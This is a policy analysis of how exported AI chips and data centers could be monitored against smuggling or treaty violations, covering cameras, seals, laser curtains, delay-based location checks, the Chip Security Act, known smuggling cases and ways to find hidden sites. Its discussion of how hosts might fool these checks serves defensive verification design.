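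An early field test at the fuel pool of Argentina's Atucha I nuclear plant in June 2018 met its goals but raised enough issues that the IAEA and its regional partner ran more tests. *Laser Curtain for Containment (LCCT) advance technology* (Moreira, Bonino and colleagues, 2020) describes a near full-scale trial in another Argentine fuel store in November 2019. The testers used two simpler scanners, which swept a single horizontal plane 2.5 meters above the floor to avoid detecting people. They wrapped cardboard boxes in white, black or aluminum paper and moved them through the plane on sticks, sometimes using one box to block the view of another.

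The system detected every event but did not always record it correctly. A black box reflected less light, and when its corners pointed at the scanners, the system recorded no outline and reported only a change in the perimeter. The two scanners were also out of sync by two seconds, which distorted the shape of moving boxes. Moreira and colleagues recommended that the system save some raw data at regular intervals even when there is no alarm, and asked for clearer review software.

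By the end of 2024, the IAEA had laser curtains in regular use at five facilities in four states and had completed a field test at a German fuel store. A third version, with new hardware and software, was in development in 2025.

Laser scanning would be harder in a server hall. The scanner that Sequeira and colleagues used has 32 laser lines spread over 40 degrees. If the lines are evenly spaced, they are about 22 centimeters apart at a distance of ten meters, so a tray less than 5 centimeters thick could pass between two of them undetected. The scanner would detect the technician carrying the tray, but technicians walk along the aisles every day, and an alarm for each of them would be useless. The verifier could instead limit alarms to a thin zone directly in front of the rack doors, which people would enter only to work on a rack. The scanner's trouble with black boxes would also matter,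 because many racks and servers are black.

### Remote video inspections

For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose a simpler system of fixed cameras in the data center. On a scheduled day, the company connects the cameras to BIS or an accredited auditor, who inspects the building, racks and serial numbers over a live link. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium. It intrudes on the operator mainly during installation and costs less than sending an inspector.

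Each camera would have an *identity certificate*, a cryptographic credential stored in its hardware that lets the auditor confirm which device the video comes from. The video would include the time and location. Every camera would be in view of at least one other, so anyone who covered or moved it would appear on the other camera's recording. The auditor would control the encrypted connection and ask staff to do unexpected things during the session.

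Suitable cameras may be hard to buy. Avellar and Grunewald would prefer the IAEA's, but those aren't commercially available. They instead suggest a model from the Swedish company Axis with a security chip and digital certificates, but they could not confirm that it attaches times and locations to its video.

The scheduled session is the weakest part of the proposal, because the host can bring missing chips back for it. The cameras are already in place, so it would make more sense to record continuously and let the auditor choose footage from any time since the last session.

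The proposal draws on two precedents, the IAEA's cameras and those that United Nations inspectors used in Iraq in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission had to make sure that Iraq did not rebuild its banned missiles. It installed remote-controlled cameras at Iraq's missile engine test stands so that it could keep checking for prohibited activity without stationing inspectors there.

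A missile test stand is easy to monitor because tests take place at a known spot and are hard to mistake for routine maintenance. The cameras also didn't cover what Iraq did elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald don't cite any violation that the cameras caught, so the case is better evidence that inspectors can run cameras in an uncooperative country than that cameras detect cheating. Iraq had also just lost a war and had little choice about accepting them. Other hosts can have cameras removed, as Iran did before the IAEA began reinstalling some at several sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*.

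### Outages, false video and unwatched recordings

The equipment can be very reliable. The IAEA reports availability above 99.9% for its digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended systems in the year to June 2025, and credits backup equipment and preventive maintenance. That figure is based on failures per use of a system, not hours out of action, so it doesn't show how long a typical outage lasts. The IAEA also says these systems helped preserve continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where inspectors had trouble reaching some facilities.

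A camera that was out of action 0.1% of the time would miss nearly nine hours a year. Two such cameras watching the same rack would both be out for only about 32 seconds a year if their failures were unrelated. But a power cut would make them fail together, and the host can cause one whenever it likes. The IAEA's cameras have long-lasting batteries for this reason. In a server hall, cameras would also need infrared lamps or a laser curtain, because the lights may go out too. After any outage, the verifier could have a random sample of chips in the affected racks attest, which would make a staged power cut much less useful to the host.

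Blind spots are harder to notice because the cameras keep working. A new cable tray, a ladder or a stack of boxes can block part of a view for weeks. Software could compare each day's pictures with a reference view and raise an alarm when a rack door is no longer visible. The verifier's staff should also walk the aisles while watching the live picture, since a floor plan won't show where a technician can stand with his back to the camera.

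A host might instead replace the video on its way out of the building with an old recording or a live AI-generated scene, but then the signatures won't match. This protection fails if the host extracts the camera's secret key, so the housing and the core have to reveal tampering.

Signing the footage also fails if the host puts a screen in front of the lens, because the camera will sign whatever it records, including an AI-generated picture of a full rack. A second camera would show someone installing the screen, and a laser scanner would measure a flat surface half a meter away where there should be an aisle. As Avellar and Grunewald argue, a host that has to deceive several independent systems at once is more likely to make a mistake. The verifier could add a lamp that flashes in a random pattern, so that a false scene would have to show the right shadows at the right moment on every camera.

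The most ordinary failure is that nobody looks at the pictures. With 800,000 a day from one site, software has to screen most of them. If it discarded 99.9%, a reviewer spending ten seconds on each of the remaining 800 would need a little over two hours a day, before following up any alarms.

The IAEA has long used software that detects movement in camera images. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* describes a newer program that synchronizes images from several cameras so a reviewer can follow an object from one view to the next. The agency has also authorized deep-learning software for reviewing images at seven facilities in Canada, which it says greatly reduces inspectors' review time. A verifier could check what the software misses by having its own staff occasionally remove a tray without telling the reviewers.

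### From fuel stores to server halls

Data centers already use cameras widely, but to protect against thieves, and the operator keeps the recordings. The performance record for the IAEA's signed pictures, tamper-indicating housings and seals comes from nuclear facilities, as do the laser curtain's test results. Cryptographic signatures will work the same way in a data center, but the software for spotting suspicious movement may not, because a nuclear fuel store can go for months with hardly any activity, while technicians work in a server hall every day.

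At nuclear plants, according to Fournier, the IAEA often analyzes radiation readings together with the pictures, which can show what caused a change in radiation. A sealed power meter on each rack could serve a similar purpose in a data center. If a rack's power use drops by a few kilowatts for two minutes, the verifier can look at the pictures from those two minutes first. Removing a working tray would cause such a drop, but so would a pause in the computation. A heater in the replica could also soon bring the power back up.

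A realistic trial would install the whole system in a working data hall for a few months and pay a team to remove trays unnoticed. The team would have the operator's help and know where the cameras are. The operator would still declare its normal repairs, so the reviewers would have to tell the thefts apart from the repairs. The trial would also measure how quickly a practiced crew can swap a tray, which determines how often the cameras have to take a picture.

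## Location checks performed by the chips themselves

Cameras, seals and laser curtains all require the host to let someone else's equipment into the building. The main alternative uses the chips already there. A *landmark*, which is a server at a known location, sends a chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away that chip can be.

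The check needs both the signature and the timing. Any computer in the right building could send a quick reply if no signature were required. If only the signature were checked, that computer could relay the exchange to the real chip in another country. An inspector on site prevents this relaying by unplugging the network.

### From milliseconds to kilometers

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If v is that speed and t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, the greatest possible distance to the chip is:

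d = v × t / 2

The round-trip time is divided by two because the signal travels out and back. A 10-millisecond round trip limits the distance to 1,000 kilometers, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to that limit.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables follow roads and coastlines, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Suppose the routers and the signature take 4 of the 10 milliseconds, and the cable is 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance. The signal then covers 600 kilometers of cable each way, and the chip is only 400 kilometers away. But the verifier doesn't know how much of the delay came from each source, so it still has to allow for 1,000 kilometers. It can tighten the limit by repeating the test many times and keeping the fastest reply, or by placing a landmark nearer to the data center.

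Even the 1,000-kilometer figure assumes ordinary fiber. Radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so to be certain, a verifier would assume a speed of 300,000 kilometers a second and allow for a distance of 1,500 kilometers.

How much a 10-millisecond reply proves depends on how far the landmark is from likely smuggling destinations. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal through fiber needs at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that answers a Singapore landmark in 10 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi wouldn't rule out the Chinese cities of Guangzhou and Nanning, which are only about 800 and 330 kilometers away. The verifier would need a reply within about 3 milliseconds to rule out Nanning. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high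 risk of diversion.

A verifier would need far more precision under an agreement between rival governments. Moving a chip to a hidden site 20 kilometers away changes the signal's round-trip time by at most 0.2 milliseconds, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Delay checks could show that the chip was still in the country, but probably not that it was still in the building.

### Stolen keys, altered delays and silence

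A host that extracts a chip's secret key can defeat the check, because any computer at the declared site could then reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. Each chip has its own key, so the host would have to repeat the extraction for every chip it wanted to move, unless it found a flaw that exposed many keys at once or the manufacturer had kept copies.

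A host can also alter the delay. Avellar and Grunewald point out that sending traffic by a roundabout route lengthens the delay and hides the chip's location. A verifier can counter this by treating a slow reply as a failed check. Fast private cables shorten the delay, so a distant chip can seem nearer than it would over the public internet. Signals still can't travel faster than light, so this works only if the verifier's time limit is generous. If the verifier accepts any reply within 40 milliseconds, to avoid constantly flagging honest operators with poor connections, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen with a good private line to Singapore might then pass. Anyone who gains control of a landmark can also falsify its timings directly.

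The largest gap is that a chip can't respond until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the checks can't locate chips in a box, a truck or a warehouse. A missing response can still be useful evidence if there is a deadline. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the Commerce Department's inspection came seven months after the large shipments of spring 2025. If a rule had required every chip to respond from its declared site within 60 days of shipment, the deadline would have passed in July with well over 10,000 chips yet to respond. Moving serial number stickers onto dummies would not have produced the missing responses.

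Installed chips also stop responding during repairs and network faults, so a verifier would have to allow some time before reacting. If software checked every chip daily and the verifier allowed a week's grace, it would learn that 1,000 chips were missing about two weeks before the end of a 23-day training run. Inspectors making 12 random visits a year, with 230 checks per visit, would have only a 50% chance of noticing those missing chips at all, because they would check only a sample.

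### The prototype and Nvidia's software

Engineers have already made a rudimentary version of delay-based checking work on H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who give no figures for its accuracy. To use it widely, chip makers would need to update the chips' built-in software, or *firmware*, and set up landmarks in or near the main data center hubs. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is $2.50 to $12.50 a chip each year if a million chips are exported. These figures don't include the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail the check.

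Nvidia has built part of such a system. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that the company's new monitoring software could estimate a chip's location from the timing of its messages to Nvidia's servers. The estimate would be about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, which usually identifies the correct country but is less reliable about the city. Nvidia had not formally confirmed the feature at that point. Avellar and Grunewald write that it has since done so, and that the feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

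Nvidia has released a free, optional product called Fleet Intelligence. A data center operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends readings such as temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, the program also collects measurements of each chip's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the chip. A separate Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. These integrity checks run daily or on demand, and the operator sees the results on a dashboard.

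Nvidia's announcement of the release doesn't mention estimating location from delays. Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so H100s, from the older Hopper generation, get health monitoring but no cryptographic check. The software is also designed for operators that want to track their own chips. A front company could decline to install it, or remove it before selling the servers. To use it for export controls, the government would have to make it compulsory, have the results sent to BIS and add the timed exchange. Adding the exchange may be the easiest step, since the newer chips already send signed messages to Nvidia every day.

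### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips, but it had not become law as of December 9, 2026. Republicans and Democrats introduced it together in May 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Supporters then sought to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures in early December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

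Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defense bill text released by a senior House Republican on December 8 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The Korean report *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (Busan Ilbo, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as the source of these requirements. Shepardson and Freifeld expected the House to vote on the bill as early as that week. It also needed to pass the Senate and be signed by the president.

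An earlier version from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how the act would work, though negotiators may have changed details since. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported data center AI chip. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a *destination of concern*, meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other that the department names. The department could choose among:

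- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another organization the department considers reliable
- timed replies to a trusted landmark
- any other method, or combination of methods, that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted

The bill calls the statements "attestations", but they involve no cryptography. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could satisfy the act with yearly inspections in one country, delay-based checks in another and, under the last option, cameras in a third.

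The June text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or location checks that need physical changes to a chip. Location checks would therefore probably rely on the chips' existing protection for their keys. The department could require stronger mechanisms later, but it would have two years to finish its first assessment and up to two more to act on it. If the act became law in December 2026, the first requirements would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not come until late 2030.

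The text would also allow the department to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip, giving inspectors a list they now lack. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, and that the original bill gave the department 180 days instead of a year.

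Another change, to the reporting duty, seems more important for delay checks. The committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, requires the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The June version says only that the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, BIS might never learn that a chip had stopped replying.

BIS would also need people to act on the reports. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee's version is *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, to write regulations, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't mention visits to data centers whose chips have stopped reporting.

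Opponents of the act include Beijing (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*) and an industry group that calls the tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do it (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*).

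### Chip checks and site monitoring compared

Delay checks and site monitoring have almost opposite strengths:

| | Delay checks | Cameras, seals and portals |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | No visitors or cameras, and the verifier may learn only a rough location | The verifier's equipment, and often its staff, on the site |
| Coverage | Every connected chip at any site, but none that are unplugged | Every chip at a monitored site, plugged in or not, but none elsewhere |
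| Speed | About a day, plus any grace period | Minutes, if someone is watching |
| Cost | A few million dollars a year for a shared network | Equipment and staff at every site |
| Resistance to a determined state | Low until chips protect their keys better | Higher, but the host can expel the staff or cut off the cameras |

The row on coverage shows why chip location checks and data center monitoring can't replace each other. If a technician unplugs a working tray and carries it to a storeroom, the chips stop replying, and the verifier can't tell whether they are on a shelf or on a truck. A camera at the door could show whether they left the building. But if a smuggler sells servers meant for a small data center that has no camera, only the missing replies would reveal it.

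The difference in the last row is smaller than it looks, because a camera also relies on a secret key. But a large site might have 280 cameras and 100,000 chips. The verifier also owns the cameras and can take any of them to its own laboratory to look for tampering, while the host owns the chips and has unsupervised access to them at all times.

Scher and Thiergart expect governments to try to defeat verification, and that difference largely explains why they would start with inspectors and cameras. They think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access, while location checks by the chips would need newly made chips, or a second processor added to existing ones, and probably better protection against tampering. They expect most of the verification methods they survey to take years of research.

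One hopeful proposal is a secure processor next to the chip, perhaps in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. Its proponents estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The processor is meant mainly for checking what a chip is computing, but the same enclosure might protect a location key. Someone would still have to fit it to every chip, and each government would have to satisfy itself that the other had not built in a way around it.

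Avellar and Grunewald focus mainly on companies and smugglers, and on an agency that can't afford to visit every data center. They rate delay checks as highly effective and "not invasive", and suggest using them as a continuous first line of detection. Video inspections would periodically confirm the results, and inspectors would visit in person any site that was high-risk or where something looked wrong. They accept that some smugglers would evade the checks, because the checks are still useful if they make evasion more expensive.

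Location checks help inspectors choose sites that are more likely to have diverted chips. Suppose BIS could make 100 visits a year to 1,000 data centers, 20 of which had diverted chips. Choosing sites at random, it would visit about two of the 20. If missing or slow replies from chips flagged 80 sites, including 15 of the 20, BIS could visit all 80 and use the other 20 visits on sites that had passed every check.

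A Chinese laboratory might still extract keys for buyers of smuggled chips. But someone would then have to send each key back to a computer at the declared site, which would have to keep answering the location checks for as long as they continued. A reseller who now only has to relabel a crate, for example as tea, would need a laboratory, an accomplice in the data center and a stand-in for every chip sold.

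## What monitoring of declared sites cannot see

A verifier can put cameras, seals and portals only at sites it knows about, so even a perfect system would cover only the chips that reach those sites. A chip stays outside the system if a middleman redirects the shipment, if a front company buys it and never declares a data center, if it was in unknown hands before monitoring began, or if a factory made it in secret. A foreign customer can also rent a chip at a declared site and use it over the internet without anything going missing.

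### The known cases

In September 2026, C4ADS described three routes by which restricted chips reach China, and data center monitoring would probably have exposed only one of them. In the first, universities and research institutes bought chips as small items in large equipment orders. C4ADS's July fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), describes a state institute that bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform" from a seller that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. The contract records only the last sale, inside China, so the chips may have come from a data center abroad or a reseller's stock, or they may have entered China before the United States restricted the A100 in October 2022.

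The 50 shipments on the second route went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and averaged about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. A dishonest data center could sell its servers one at a time like this, but so could any reseller, which would have no racks to monitor.

The third route is through companies with opaque ownership, such as Megaspeed. Cameras can't show who owns a company, but a monitored portal could have helped explain the 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites. It would have shown the gap between imports and arrivals while the gap was still small.

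Most of the cases known from prosecutions and press investigations would also have escaped data center monitoring. The chip counts here come from Epoch AI:

| Alleged case | Would monitoring of declared data centers have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Super Micro's sales to a front company, about 80,000 chips | No. The company had no data center that could hold the servers, and the dummies stood in a warehouse. |
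| Shuwei Shao's order of more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company | Only if the servers reached a monitored data center before going to China |
| A broker who calls himself William, 2,400 chips | Possibly, if the servers left a data center after an inspection |
| Nine smaller cases, about 26,000 chips in total | Mostly not, because the chips went through middlemen |

William's order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. The buyer presumably had to show Nvidia's staff working servers somewhere. If the servers were moved after the visit, a permanent camera or portal would have recorded the move.

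Monitoring would catch much more if buyers could receive chips only at monitored sites. The front company in the Super Micro case would have had to bring its first large order through a portal, and Super Micro could have refused to ship the next one until it did. But such a rule would be far too expensive for a university with a single server, so it would need an exemption for small buyers. Smugglers who order through shell companies would try to use it too.

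### Rented chips

According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. A verifier checking those data centers for missing chips would have found none, because the plan did not involve moving the chips.

Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, subject to sanctions lists and restrictions on how the chips are used, so the gap is mostly in the law. It still complicates investigations of companies like Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports allegations that Megaspeed either re-exported its chips or made them available to Chinese companies. A portal record could show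 whether the chips had left, but not who was using those that remained. Costello, of the data company WireScreen, found that Chinese military buyers increasingly relied on rented computing, as well as on shell companies and other intermediaries.

BIS would need customer records from cloud companies to catch forbidden rentals. Verifying an agreement that limits training would require checking what the chips compute anyway, so the customer's location would matter less.

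### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspections of declared nuclear sites have failed to reveal secret ones. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state declares its nuclear facilities and inspectors check the material in them. Iraq had such an agreement, yet it came close to building a nuclear weapon with the help of secret facilities before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Baker, inspectors also failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. The experts he cites think negotiators left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report such sites.

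After Iraq, governments gave the inspectors wider powers. States that accept an Additional Protocol must declare more of their nuclear activities, and inspectors can ask to visit any location in the country, with some exceptions. More than half of the states that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have accepted a protocol, but many have not.

Inspectors can use a right to visit secret sites only if they know where to look. Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, and routine inspections were not the main prompt in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it used special powers granted by the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

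Four cases are a small sample, and the tip about Syria's reactor came only after Israel had bombed it. Routine inspections in North Korea also revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Still, these cases suggest that a verifier of AI chips would depend heavily on national intelligence agencies to find hidden sites.

AI inspectors would also have less physical evidence to work with than nuclear inspectors. Uranium work leaves distinctive particles, which inspectors found at three suspected sites in Iran. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. If a host removes the chips before inspectors arrive, the empty room shows only that someone once needed a lot of power and cooling.

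### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centers, partly because so few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. They conclude that nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips.

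A known factory could still produce more chips than it reports. Baker suggests putting counters on the production machines, checking purchases of materials, and monitoring the exits as inspectors did at Votkinsk. Each chip would enter a register when it was made and stay there until someone destroyed it.

Baker suggests putting cameras and GPS devices on the vehicles carrying the chips. A GPS device shows where the truck is, but someone may have removed the crate or replaced its chips with replicas, so the receiving site would need to test a sample on arrival. Such a system would raise an alarm within days of the due date if a shipment were redirected.

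### The first count

Factory registration doesn't cover the millions of chips already sold. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, the building that houses it may not be. Epoch AI had identified the data centers that house only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large ones.

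A million chips is a huge gap under MIRI's proposed training limit. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues propose finding the largest clusters first:

| Size of cluster, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for finding it | Time the smallest cluster in the group needs to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
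| Over 16 | Two years | Two years |

Each deadline falls at about the time the smallest cluster in the group could finish a banned run, so larger clusters in the group could finish before it. A site with 5,000 H100s could finish in under two and a half days, a week before its deadline.

Under the MIRI plan, owners would have to report their clusters, and each government would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip and server makers. On the first day, staff would go to the largest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. Governments could also buy chips from small owners, interview technicians, run sting operations against smugglers and watch the chip repair trade. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the sales records and visit places that use unusual amounts of electricity. They might also visit every aluminum smelter to check that none had become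 a data center.

A government that expects an agreement could move chips to a secret site during negotiations, and its own chip makers could supply false sales records. Scher and colleagues therefore want intelligence agencies to estimate, before the agreement takes effect, how many chips other countries have and where they are.

### Finding a hidden data center

Satellites can help find large data centers but are likely to miss small ones. In tests cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, an image classifier made by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four that were smaller. A 10-megawatt site needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd next to a fairly small building, but a hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

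These results come from a single analysis of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one, especially if the classifier mislabels many warehouses as data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a government could hide a site with 10,000 chips and perhaps, with difficulty, one with 100,000.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, is more skeptical about finding unknown sites. It judges ordinary satellite photographs most useful for following construction at a known location. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, for example, a photograph showed unfinished foundations 18 days before the developer announced that the steel structures were complete. Photographs can't show chips inside a building, but thermal images might show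 their heat. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take such images at 3.5-meter resolution.

Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They draw it day and night, while most businesses use far less when closed. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six typically had an average load above 90% of their peak. If the same share held for the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to visit. The sample wasn't representative, and a national model gives a far smaller number.

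There is a good precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites in the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site used roughly as much power as 16 H100s. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with the power its meters recorded, and eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%.

A more careful violator would hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. To conceal 20,000 H100s, which draw about 32 megawatts, the factory would need to use about five times that much power. Only around fifty American industrial sites do, and inspectors could visit all of them. Smaller clusters could be hidden in many more places. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding them would take about as many inspections as the American workplace safety agency carries out, roughly 30,000 a year.

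Parshall excludes sites that generate their own power. The method also relies on utilities to report their data honestly, so it is better at catching companies than at catching governments. A state hiding its own data center could order the utility to falsify the records.

A state might also build a data center underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site for 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but repairs would be extremely difficult. A verifier would be most likely to notice it during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. A site in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the construction as mining.

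Even a declared data center could contain undeclared chips, either in a hidden room or mixed in with the declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking for hidden rooms. Inspectors would also need to look for undeclared chips, not just sample the declared ones.

Construction workers, electricians and engineers may know about a site that satellites and power data miss. Scher and colleagues want governments to encourage whistleblowers, who they think would be common if the public were seriously worried about AI. But a small site employs few people, and a state could choose them for their loyalty.

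All of these methods produce suspicions that inspectors have to check in person. The verifier would need the right to inspect a suspected site at short notice, before the host could remove the chips. The cooling plant and power lines would be harder to remove, so inspectors who came too late might still find good evidence of what the building was for.

### Whether partial coverage helps

Monitoring only the declared sites could still help by forcing smugglers to rely more on other routes. Suppose a smuggler wants 10,000 chips. A front company with a real data center might be able to divert them all in one operation, while shell companies that buy 200 chips at a time would need 50 orders. If each order had a 5% chance of attracting attention, the smuggler would have about an 8% chance of completing all 50 unnoticed.

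The 5% figure is only an illustration. Monitoring data centers probably has a modest benefit for export controls today, because most of the known diversion happens before the chips are installed. If resellers and shell companies can handle more chips without much extra risk, monitoring will mostly shift diversion to them.

Partial coverage would be more valuable under an international agreement, because declared sites would hold most of the world's chips. If those chips couldn't leave and new ones went only to monitored sites, hidden data centers would be limited to the chips they had when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the verifier would then need to find hidden chips only once, at the start.

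Nuclear history partly supports this argument. According to Baker, the weapons programs that relied on secret facilities while under standard safeguards all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. But a secret nuclear program needs years of construction and specialized equipment. Someone with 1,000 hidden H100s needs only a building with enough power and cooling, so other governments would have much less time to find the chips.

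## Matching the records, handling alarms and the cost of running the system

A monitored data center produces several records of the same chips, made by different people and devices. When a chip moves, each record should change in a way that fits the declared reason for the move. A record that doesn't fit is the verifier's first sign of diversion.

| Record | Who or what makes it | What it should match |
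|---|---|---|
| Chip register | The host, using the manufacturers' serial numbers | The chips that inspectors find in the racks |
| Exit log | The verifier's staff at the portals | Changes to the register |
| Seal record | Electronic seals on the rack doors | The host's declared maintenance |
| Camera record | The verifier's cameras | Seal openings and declared maintenance |
| Sampled inspections | Visiting or resident inspectors | The register |

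The simplest check is whether the total in the register changes by the number of chips recorded in the exit log. This check does not detect a chip passed out of a window, because neither record changes. The verifier needs the seals, cameras and inspections to catch that kind of removal.

### One missing server

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. At 2:10 a.m., the seal on one rack records that the door was open for nine minutes. The cameras show two technicians replacing a server. By noon, the host still hasn't declared any work on that rack. Someone probably forgot to file a form, so the verifier sends a query and gives the host a day to answer.

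The host replies that the server failed, that technicians replaced it with a spare, and that the failed server is in the repair room. The verifier can check this in three ways. The seal on the spare-parts store should have recorded an opening, the camera in the repair room should show the server arriving, and attestation should show that the chips now in the rack are the spare's. If all three checks support the host's account, the verifier updates the register and closes the query. In this case, the first check fails because nobody opened the spare-parts store that night.

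Inspectors go to the rack on Wednesday afternoon. The server there fails attestation, and the repair room is empty. The missing server could still be in another rack, so they check all 1,250 racks. At two minutes each, this takes five inspectors a little over eight hours. If they don't find it, they search the exit log and the portal's X-ray images for any load that could have hidden a server.

By Thursday evening, the verifier may know that eight chips are missing and roughly when they left, but not who took them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests relying on a duty to report violations. A company or government can usually discover a violation on its own premises sooner than a foreign verifier can, so its failure to report one is evidence of complicity. A host that reported the loss early on Tuesday was probably robbed, while one that invented a spare is more likely to have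 been complicit.

Eight missing chips would hardly justify a formal accusation under an international agreement, since they would need about four years to reach MIRI's proposed training limit. The verifier could add them to a running total of unexplained losses across all the host's sites and make an accusation when the total reaches an agreed number. That number should be well below a dangerous amount. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a violator could combine several small violations, for example by hiding some chips and misusing others at a declared site. It therefore suggests halving the threshold for each kind of violation.

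### From a query to an accusation

The same paper lists possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. The verifier can first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for instance by checking more chips and interviewing more staff. It can then demand more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it can ask the host to switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation, and the other governments can impose a partial penalty.

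Each step needs a deadline. If the query takes one day, the visit two days and the closer investigation a week, ten days have passed. A skilled operator could finish a banned run on 1,000 diverted H100s in about 12 days, which would leave governments two days to agree on a response and carry it out. Even if the run took 23 days, they would have less than two weeks, which is too short for a month-long exchange of letters.

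Switching off the host's declared chips would be expensive and might not help. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing a site with 10,000 chips costs $480,000 a day. The pause stops any violation on the chips still at the site but has no effect on the missing ones, so after a diversion it is useful mainly as pressure on the host.

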